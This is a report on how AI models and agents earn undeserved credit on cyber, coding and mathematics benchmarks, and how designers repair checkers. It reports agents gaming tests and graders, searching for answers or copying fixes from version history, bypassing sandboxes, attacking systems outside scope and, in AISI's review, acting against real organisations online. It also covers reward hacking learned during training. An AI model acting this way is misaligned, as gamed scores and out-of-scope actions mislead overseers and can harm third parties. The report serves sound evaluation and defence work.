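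CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 memory errors in open-source software, uses a stricter state check. The agent submits an input that should crash a program. According to Yan, the input passes only if it crashes the flawed version and runs cleanly on the version the developers fixed. An input that crashes both must be exploiting something other than that flaw. A similar comparison would catch an agent that floods a web server, because the flood would take down the repaired server too. It would not catch every substitute for the intended exploit, since a repaired version may differ in other ways.

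### The repairs in CVE-Bench 2.0

One of the eight goals is to make the web application send a request to a server it is not supposed to contact. The original checker tested only whether that server had received a request. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that an agent built on GPT-4o kept passing one such task, although the intended attack required building a malicious website. They investigated because the task seemed too hard for such a weak model, and found that the agent was contacting the server directly over a shared network. The server now accepts requests only from the web application. This change affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

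The other repair concerns attacks on databases that never show their contents to the attacker. The attacker can tell the database to pause for five seconds if, for example, the first letter of a password is "a", and learn the answer from the delay. Repeating this for other letters and positions reveals the whole password. The original checker looked for a pause command in the database's log, but the log can contain commands that never ran. When a query joins two conditions with "and" and the first is false, the database skips the second, including any pause command inside it. An agent could therefore pass without learning anything from the database.

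Agents now have to extract data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Some of the earlier passes may have been accidental. One agent in the original study had sqlmap, which tries many database attacks automatically and can leave pause commands in the log even if every attack fails.

Zhu and colleagues' paper on the checklist behind these repairs describes the improvement as 33% "in absolute terms", meaning percentage points. However, the figures don't fit a score over the whole benchmark. The loopholes affected three and nine of the 40 tasks, so even an agent that passed every affected task before a repair and none afterwards would lose only 7.5 or 22.5 points. The original study also put its best agent at 13% in the abstract and 25% elsewhere, and neither score could fall by 32.5 points. The reported falls must therefore come from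 a smaller set of tasks, or include other changes or chance differences between runs. Zhu and colleagues do not state the denominator. Both loopholes clearly mattered on the tasks they affected, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much the benchmark as a whole overstated agents' abilities.

Version 2.0 also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and another that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.1 then stopped accepting arbitrary file uploads as a pass and required agents to run code on the server instead. Not all developers have moved to the repaired versions. *CyberEvolver* lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026, on version 1.0. That score may include passes through loopholes that the designers had already closed.

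### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The repairs came from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in which Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions for task validity and outcome validity into items that a designer can check. A third part of the checklist covers how designers report a benchmark's weaknesses. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

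The checklist has three requirements for state checks. The checker should accept every state that a successful agent could produce. It should examine the parts of the system that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. The required state should be complex enough that trivial or random changes are unlikely to produce it.

The do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because those tasks don't meet the last requirement. Their required state is the same as their starting state. The agent passes only 6% of the retail tasks, which use the same checker, because fewer of them are impossible by design. Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks require text from the database to appear in the reply, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them.

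Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find such tasks, but Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench and WebArena all failed the checklist item on reporting results for trivial agents.

State checks can also reject correct work. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, has checkers that look for particular elements on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

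Cybench satisfied every item on the checklist for task validity and outcome validity, including a flag too complex to guess and an answer that the agent could not directly access. It lost points only for reporting, partly because it had no measures against contamination. Yet Milner and colleagues later found no support for 31.0% of the Cybench flags their agents recovered. The checklist assesses the benchmark as released, but evaluators add their own environment, tools and network access. For instance, CAISI found that agents had read one Cybench flag in a configuration file that was accidentally accessible in CAISI's set-up.

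### CAISI's review of three benchmarks

CAISI's transcript review is useful for comparing benchmarks because the same group applied the same method to cyber and coding tasks. People also confirmed each successful case.

| Benchmark | How agents passed | Successful cases | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found a flag or walkthrough online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | 2 by o3 | 0.1% |
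| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Fitted the code to the tests | 5 by o4-mini | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Caused the effect without the intended flaw | Several models, no count given | 4.8% |

The two SWE-bench rates come from 2,490 runs, in which five models each attempted every task once. Seven of those runs contained a successful exploit. Claude Opus 4 also found later changes in a project's version history, but none of them fixed the bug it was working on.

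The CVE-Bench cases involved Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would put the server into an endless loop. Instead it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the checker recorded a success. Such an attack requires little skill and does not exploit the flaw being tested.

CVE-Bench's exploit rate is 16 times Cybench's. Some difference in this direction makes sense, because state checks look for an effect that can have many causes, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. CAISI used an internal version of CVE-Bench with only 15 tasks, some public and some private. Several models exploited the same few tasks, and CAISI's chart highlights three. If all the exploits had been on those three tasks and every task had been run equally often, the rate would have been 24% on the three and zero on the other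 twelve. Adding or removing one task like those three would then change the overall rate considerably.

Failed exploit attempts were far more common than successful ones. Besides guessing flags, agents edited their own copy of the target's source code to remove its protections, which had no effect on the real target. Seven models tried this on CVE-Bench, most often o4-mini and o1. On SWE-bench, all five models edited test files that the checker later restored, and o3 tried to make the tests load a newer version of the library. Cybench's 0.3% rate would be much higher if it counted all attempts, because every model guessed flags there.

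The comparison is limited because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes. The set of models and the number of runs per task varied between benchmarks, so a pooled rate gives more weight to the models CAISI ran most. The reviewer models could also have missed cases, and CAISI calls its percentages lower bounds. CAISI also acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench flags, or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench.

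Other studies of Cybench found much higher rates. Kouremetis and colleagues cite the earlier audit by Stein and colleagues, which found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs relied on published write-ups or overwritten tests.

| Study of Cybench | What counts | Share of successes | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes through an online flag or walkthrough | not given | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Passes through a write-up or overwritten tests | 3.4% | not given |
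| Milner and colleagues | Flags with no attack or accepted derivation | 31.0% | about 11% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | 37.1% | 15.4% |

The 15.4% comes from dividing Kouremetis and colleagues' 78 cheated passes by all 506 runs in which agents had no instructions about cheating. Using the same denominator for both reduces the gap with CAISI from a factor of about 120 to about 50. The remaining difference must come from models, tasks, tools and definitions. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every agent a search tool and used only the 23 challenges of medium difficulty. Their count also includes passes in which the agent searched for a write-up but might have solved the challenge without one.

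### Attempts on the UK institute's cyber tasks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often five models tried to cheat on its own flag-based cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and three of them can be compared with Kouremetis and colleagues' results for the same models on Cybench.

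| Model | Attempts on AISI's tasks | Attempts on Cybench, no rule against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | not tested |

Both columns count attempts, whether or not they worked, so AISI's rates of 7.8% to 14.1% are not comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successes. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score and knows of no successful cheating in its published scores.

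Models most often tried to search the internet for solutions, attack a system other than the target (including the one they were running on), or probe the evaluation software for the answer. They often tried several methods, sometimes in the same run. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's tended to bypass their sandbox restrictions.

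AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suggests that the details of a model's training matter more. Five models are too few to rule out a modest trend. Each model had 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of two to three percentage points either way, or more if runs on the same task tend to end alike. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the three OpenAI models may not differ.

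Among models tested on the same tasks, the highest rate is less than twice the lowest. The three models that appear in both studies attempted to cheat two to five times as often on Cybench. Each Cybench rate comes from only 23 runs, so the individual ratios are rough, but the rate was higher on Cybench for all three models. The test conditions seem to have mattered more than which of these models was tested. On Cybench, the agents could use a search tool to find published solutions, and no rule prohibited using them.

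### Does a hacking task blur what is allowed?

In a cyber task, an agent has to get past protections and take something that its owner has hidden, which an agent fixing a bug ordinarily has no reason to do. The same action can therefore be the solution or a violation, depending on where it happens. For example, reading a file called "flag" is the goal if the file is on the target, but it is cheating if the file is on the agent's own machine.

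This makes exploits harder to recognise, even for reviewers. When Kouremetis and colleagues scanned transcripts for suspicious commands, the scan also picked out agents that were reading the flag from the target as part of a legitimate attack. Milner and colleagues used a keyword detector to identify unsupported flags from the command that first revealed each one. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the properly earned ones, so it barely distinguished between them. CAISI's reviewer models also raised false alarms on flag challenges until they received the intended solutions.

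Unclear rules also make it harder to decide what counts as cheating. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt forbade agents to look up additional details of the vulnerability and told them to use only the files and machines provided. CAISI nevertheless considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The prompt also did not forbid crashing a server by brute force. GPT-4o did what the instructions asked when it flooded the server with random data, and a person hired to take the server offline might have done the same. CAISI's new prompt allows agents to inspect the source code and warns them that causing the effect without exploiting the specified flaw will count as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript reviews.

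The models tended to tell AISI afterwards that their cheating was allowed, and described it as wrong less than half of the time, which partly fits this explanation. But a model has an obvious reason to excuse an action when someone asks about it, and the models' written reasoning during the runs includes cases that no misunderstanding can explain. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using one part of the system would break the rules, then chose a different action that the rules also prohibited. AISI also reported a separate incident in which agents in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding about a detail of scope.

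Ambiguous rules do not explain all of the cheating. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, the strictest instructions explicitly listed what agents must not do, and they cut the share of runs with a cheating attempt from 33.0% to 8.5%. Those instructions also threatened automatic failure, which may account for some of the reduction, so the reduction is probably an upper limit on how much of the cheating came from misunderstanding.

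## Mathematics checked by answer matching, model graders or proof checkers

A mathematics problem usually gives a model less to attack than a coding or cyber task. On many benchmarks the model only writes a reply and has no access to the machine that scores it, so there is no test file to edit and no server to search for a flag. A model can still earn undeserved credit by guessing the answer, by submitting an empty reply that a model grader accepts, or by proving a formal statement that differs from the intended problem.

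### Equal answers that fail to match

If the stored answer is √2/2 and a model replies 1/√2, a checker that compares text rejects the reply even though the two numbers are equal. A better checker reads both as formulas and tests whether their difference is zero. It would accept 1/√2, but it might still reject 90° when the stored answer is 0.5π, or 180 minutes when it is 3 hours, unless someone has written a rule for those units.

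Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such mismatches happen. They tested three widely used rule-based checkers, one that mostly compares text and two that parse mathematical notation, on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on one of the harder problem sets, and less than 60% on general science questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct, after confirming on 1,000 examples that it agreed closely with human annotators.

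The checkers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder problems with more complicated answers. This can understate real progress. For example, if a weak model solves 50% of the problems and a stronger one solves 80%, but the checker accepts 98% of the weak model's correct answers and 86% of the stronger model's, they score 49% and 69%, a gap of 20 points instead of 30.

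Wrong tests in a coding task can encourage exploits, because the agent sees a failure that it can't fix honestly. Answer matching mostly avoids this during an evaluation, since the model normally gives one answer and never learns whether it was marked correct.

### Guesses that match

Answer matching can't distinguish a derivation from a good guess. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. The first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are all squares, so a model might guess 1,000² and be right. Another problem asks for the largest number of regions made inside a circle by joining six points on its edge with straight lines. With two, three, four and five points the answers are 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests 32, but the correct answer is 31. A model that guessed from the pattern both times would get credit only for the first problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists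 correct answers from invalid reasoning among the known weaknesses of checkers that examine only the outcome.

Designers can at least make blind guesses useless. Most answers in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, are large integers or complicated symbolic numbers, so random guessing scores about 0%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). This matters most when evaluators count a problem as solved if at least one of many runs gets it right.

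Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, then picked ten problems that no model had solved and tried each 100 more times. All 1,000 attempts failed, which suggests that GPT-5's average chance of a lucky answer on those problems was below about 0.3%.

Educated guesses are harder to prevent. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes the original FrontierMath paper on one problem where a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer accurately. The paper argued that guessing didn't work on most of the problems, because models still failed nearly all of them. That argument weakened as scores rose. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying that heuristic shortcuts produced most of the early solutions in the hardest of three tiers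 and many in the middle tier. About 10% of the solved problems were in the hardest tier and 50% in the middle one, so shortcuts could account for anywhere from about 5% to more than half of the early successes.

Whether a numerical shortcut counts as an exploit depends on the definition of "exploit". Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who judged both solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. If the designer's intent is the standard, these solutions fall short of what the problems were supposed to measure. But mathematicians often use numerical experiments, and the model broke no rule.

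FrontierMath avoids many formatting mismatches by telling the model what type of answer to give and providing a separate tool for submitting it, but its problems and stored answers have needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The wiki systems-analysis.ru counts 338 problems in the new version, so the revision affected 147 of the original 350, or 42%, although some corrections may have been minor. GPT-5.2 Pro had earlier received no credit for correct answers to two problems because the problems were faulty.

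### Model graders that accept empty replies

A model grader for mathematics normally receives the question, the stored answer and the reply, and classifies the reply as correct or incorrect. It can match 180 minutes to 3 hours without a special rule. Huang and colleagues found that using a model grader to re-examine the replies a rule-based checker had rejected increased the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points. More than 98% of the answers that the combined checker accepted were still correct.

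Model graders can also accept replies that contain no answer, which a text comparison would never do. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was replying with phrases such as "Solution", which the grader kept accepting. They then tested ten replies with no content on a range of graders, using five collections of mathematics and general reasoning questions. The replies included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word for "solution" in several languages.

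| Grader | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist empty replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These figures correspond to s in the earlier formula, the chance that an exploit earns credit once a model has tried it, and not to exploit rates. A model that never tries an exploit has an exploit rate of zero, even if the grader accepts every blank reply.

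The rates also depend on the combination of grader and questions. GPT-4o accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 35.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of primary-school arithmetic, but on 3.9% of problems from AIME, a difficult contest. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it on 14.8% of the GSM8K problems and 56.2% of the AIME problems. So neither collection is easier to exploit in general, and a designer who tests a grader on one set of questions learns little about how it will behave on another.

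High accuracy on normal replies doesn't show that a model grader will reject empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did on normal replies (0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. Normal test sets miss this because they contain few empty replies.

#### What helps and what doesn't

Zhao and colleagues trained the Master-RM graders on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 replies they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. This nearly eliminated the mistake, even for empty replies not in the training data, and didn't reduce the graders' accuracy on normal replies.

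Removing the question from the grader's prompt also cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of secondary-school problems. A grader that is given the question may start solving it, and then compare the stored answer with its own solution instead of with the reply. On a collection of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

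Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts had mixed results. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one collection but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. It also raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with 13 kinds of misleading reply on 471 problems and got very different results for Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted only 0.4% of replies that consisted of empty symbols, compared with 67% for much the same trick in the other study. The prompt probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues describe including the question as an improvement they made for their specially trained graders, which suggests that the general models graded without it.

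Graders that output only a verdict did best in Huang and colleagues' test. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the misleading replies in each main category. When a grader writes out its reasoning first, the reply can influence that reasoning as well as the verdict.

#### Exploits that appear during training

Developers often use the same checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts many problems and the checker's verdict is the reward, so the model can learn a habit from a mistake that the checker makes consistently.

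Huang and colleagues gave a small grader extra training, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers, and then used it to reward another model. After about 450 rounds of training, that model began earning rewards with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The recorded reward surged while the share of answers GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply. The best version of the model averaged 55.6% on standard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rule-based checker alone and 57.3% when the original, less accurate grader supplemented that checker.

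The original grader had nearly the same weakness, accepting 23.6% of the empty symbols compared with 29.5% for the retrained one, but the model never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models they trained weren't strong enough to find the loophole. In the earlier formula, f stayed close to zero even though the loophole would often have worked.

It is unclear how often the latest graders accept empty replies. *Wrong the Same Way*, from November 2026, still lists accepting symbols and stock openings as a weakness of model graders, but it cites Zhao and colleagues and adds no new measurements. The graders in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and their rates may be much too high for current models. A benchmark designer can check a grader easily by submitting a blank reply to every question.

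### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A model might have to prove, for example, that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

1. The designer writes this statement in Lean's language.
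2. The model writes a proof, often as a series of commands such as "split the goal into two parts".
3. Lean's front end runs the commands and builds a proof term, a complete record of the argument. Here the term takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order.
4. The kernel checks the term against a short list of logical rules. It confirms that the first item returned proves Q, that the second proves P, and that the two together prove the statement.
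5. Lean adds the theorem to its record of proved results.

Only the kernel has to be right for this to work. A flawed command in step 3 produces a bad term, which the kernel rejects in step 4. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds that users can export a proof and check it with a separate program, which protects against bugs in the kernel.

Proof checkers also remove the problem of lucky guesses. A model can guess the right final number without any valid reasoning behind it, but a proof is valid even if the model found it by luck.

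Lean also rejects a lot of good mathematics. A human reader accepts "by symmetry, the other case is the same", but Lean requires the other case in full or a proof of the symmetry. On ProofBench, a Lean benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, a model gets up to 40 turns per problem and no partial credit. A model can score low because it couldn't solve the problems or because it couldn't write its solutions in Lean.

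### Gaps, axioms and a bug in the front end

Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. The file still compiles, with a warning, so people can work on a long proof in pieces. A checker that only tests whether the file compiles would accept a proof that consists entirely of "sorry".

An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean assumes without proof. A model could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept this proof because the theorem follows from the axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a benchmark's checker can compare that list with the three standard axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes such an inspection of ten published results. Their main files contained no gaps, no added axioms, and no use of a command that relies on compiled code outside the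 kernel.

Sometimes the software around the kernel fails to report a gap in a proof. In 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reports that Lean users found at least three invalid proofs among its published solutions, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on a set of Putnam competition problems. The invalid proofs combined a search command that leaves a gap with a particular kind of type mismatch, and a bug in the front end of Lean 4.9.0 then hid the gap. Lean never added the theorems to its record of proved results, but DeepSeek's checker apparently relied only on the error messages and didn't check that record.

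Rute describes this as something the model had learned, which is plausible because a model in training would have earned a reward each time the trick worked. However, three proofs are too few to show how often the model used it. Poiroux, Rute and Baksys (2025) had first considered whether the fault lay in a separate tool that passes proofs to Lean. Rute suggested searching the solutions for the suspicious command and rechecking all of them independently, which is a good precaution whenever the same program is used to reward a model in training and to score it.

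### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a proof without gaps or added axioms establishes only the statement written in Lean, which can differ from the intended problem in several ways.

A statement's assumptions may contradict each other. If a theorem begins "let n be a whole number that is less than 5 and greater than 7", any conclusion about n follows, because no such number exists. Rute (2025) gave inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as a simple example of how an AI system could make a worthless proof look convincing. Rute's more sophisticated example was exploiting a real bug in Lean's logic. Rute thought such cases had been rare up to December 2025 but could become more common.

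Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a familiar formula. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a designer wants to ask whether two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero, and writes this as a − b = 0 with a and b unequal. In ordinary arithmetic the answer is no, but in Lean, a = 2 and b = 5 satisfy the equation. A model that proves the answer is yes has solved the problem as written, perhaps without detecting the mismatch, and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

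Comparator checks submitted proofs for problems introduced by the submission. It takes the statement from the designer's file and confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement with only the permitted axioms. In December 2025 Rute considered Comparator a beta version at best, but the Lean project now uses it to automatically verify submissions to its public leaderboard. Comparator can't detect errors in the designer's file, so reviewers also examine new problems before they enter the benchmark. InfoQ (2025) quotes Glazer's concern that some of the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 examples may have had such errors.

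In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematics problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this means reading the statements and definitions, which is usually much quicker than checking a proof but still takes time when there are many statements.

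The exploit rate on a Lean benchmark can't exceed the pass rate, because every successful exploit counts as a pass. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. To pass a problem, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra passed two problems (3%) and the other four systems passed none, so the exploit rate was at most 3% for GPT-6 Astra and zero for the rest. The results also suggest that few of the problem statements have easily exploited flaws, since such a flaw would probably have let several systems pass.

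Epoch AI adds a human check for its collection of open problems. A problem's page shows when a checker accepts a solution, but the headline count rises only after a mathematician confirms the solution (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

### Changing only the checker

Most of the evidence above compares checkers that differ in many ways, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, changed a single feature of the checker. Their tasks come from SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains heading east or west and has to find a rule that explains each train's direction.

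Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. An honest answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can instead write "train 0 goes east". Both answers pass a checker that only tests whether the answer gives each listed train the right direction.

The stricter checker renames the trains and cars before testing the answer. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. Like a held-out test, renaming catches answers that fit only the examples the model saw, but the designer doesn't have to write new puzzles. An answer counts as an exploit if it passes the first checker but fails the stricter one.

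Helff and colleagues first evaluated existing models on 1,000 puzzles each, with one attempt per puzzle. The last column follows from their accuracy figures.

| Model | Exploits, share of all puzzles | Exploits, share of answers the weaker checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 36.8% | about 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 8.3% | about 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 3.2% | about 5% |
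| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0% | 0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | about 0.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several others | 0% | 0% |

The exploits were concentrated in the harder puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced none on the 250 easiest, but on the 250 hardest, exploits made up about 96% of the answers that the weaker checker accepted.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the models without such training showed it. The association is weaker than they conclude, because two Olmo models with RLVR training had no exploits either, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. They also interpret some of GPT-5's answers as attempts at concealment, because it wrote a list of individual cars in the form of a general rule. But the task asked for a rule, so GPT-5 may have been following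 the required format.

The training experiment is stronger evidence of a cause because only the checker differed between runs. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the weaker checker and the other with the stricter one. With the weaker checker, the score the model was trained on and its score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The first then kept climbing while the second levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, on a small model and one type of puzzle.

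### An arithmetic puzzle in an editable folder

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mathematics exact and puts the loophole in the surrounding software. It is based on a number game in which a player given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26 could answer 3 × 7 + 5. A program can verify such an answer perfectly, so there is almost nothing to exploit in the puzzle itself.

The model receives two files. One contains the puzzle's numbers and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by changing the target to a number it knows how to reach or by making the test accept any answer. A second checker, which the model can't influence, compares the answer with the original puzzle. A run counts as an exploit if it passes the editable test but fails this second check.

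Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 of these puzzles to produce examples for training other models. About 1.2% of the 15,599 runs that passed the editable test were exploits. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, and it tended to do so when it couldn't find a solution. The 1.2% rate is the only figure in the study comparable to the spontaneous exploit rates on ordinary benchmarks.

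The much higher rates come from models that Khalifa and colleagues trained. When they trained eight small open models with the editable test as the reward, only two learned to exploit it. The other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained the models that hadn't learned to cheat on o4-mini's examples, 1.2% of which were exploits, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B went from almost no exploits to exploiting the test in 96.3% of its runs in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B still had almost none. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

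The examples also affected which loophole a model used. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target instead.

Some of the exploiting carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of one coding model's passing solutions that contained an exploit rose from 4% to 41% after both stages of training. The *Countdown-Code* tricks didn't apply there, so these exploits mostly hard-coded the visible tests' expected answers. A language model identified the exploits, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the 41% is less certain than the rates on the puzzle.

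*Wrong the Same Way* describes a disagreement among researchers about how much reinforcement learning adds to existing exploits. Some think training tolerates a fair number of wrong verdicts and any exploits come from the original model, while others think training actively amplifies them. *Countdown-Code* gives some support to both views, since most models ignored the loophole until they had seen a few examples, and many then used it constantly. The kind of error probably matters too, because a checker that always accepts a disabled test favours that particular trick, whereas one that accepts 20% of wrong answers at random favours none.

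A developer can't always see this from the training scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that even the complete record of a training run may not be enough to determine how many of the accepted answers were correct. Someone has to check a sample of the answers independently. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the checker before training starts by sending it many deliberately faulty submissions and recording which pass.

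## What the agent can read, change and reach

A program can perfectly verify answers to the puzzles in *Countdown-Code*, yet models learned to cheat because they could edit the file containing the test. Benchmarks with the same kind of checker can grant very different permissions, which cover what an agent can read, what it can change, and what it can reach over a network.

An agent needs some access to do honest work. To repair software, for example, it has to read the code, edit it and sometimes download a library. But the checker's verdict is reliable only if the agent doesn't have the answer and nobody has altered the files and programs that produce it. The trust boundary separates what the agent can influence from what the checker relies on. A permission becomes a loophole when it lets the agent cross that boundary or obtain the answer.

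| Permission | Usually harmless | A loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The project's code and documentation | A file that contains the answer, or enough to work it out |
| Change | Files the checker restores or ignores | Anything the checker later runs, loads or reads |
| Reach | The internet, if no answer is online | A site with the answer, or a machine that affects the score |

Reading the scoring code can show an agent how to fake an answer, as it probably did for o3 on RE-Bench, though it doesn't normally supply a real one.

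### Fixes left in the version history

Most projects in coding benchmarks use Git, a system that stores past versions of the code with a description of each change. To build a task, the designer resets the files to their state just before programmers fixed a bug. But if the designer's copy of the project is more recent than the fix, its history still contains the fix. An agent can search the history for the bug's number or a phrase from the bug report and copy the fix.

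NIST reported in 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had discovered agents searching the code's history for later versions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such run, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the commit (a recorded change) that fixed the Django bug it was working on. The model noted that the fix was not yet in its copy of the code and submitted an identical patch, including the comments. The task was supposed to measure whether the model could write a fix, although a programmer on a real project might sensibly reuse an existing one.

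The best-known case is IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-weight coding model whose developer, IQuestLab, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. *Hodoscope* (2026) explains that the evaluation used outdated copies of the task environments, whose repository history still contained future fixes. According to Wang and colleagues, the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from that history. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that IQuestLab reran the evaluation in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

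*Hodoscope* rediscovered the leak by comparing about 4,000 of the model's actions with about 8,000 by four other models. The history searches that revealed the leak made up only 2.0% of all the actions. Copying a fix takes very few commands, so a reviewer who skims a transcript can easily miss it.

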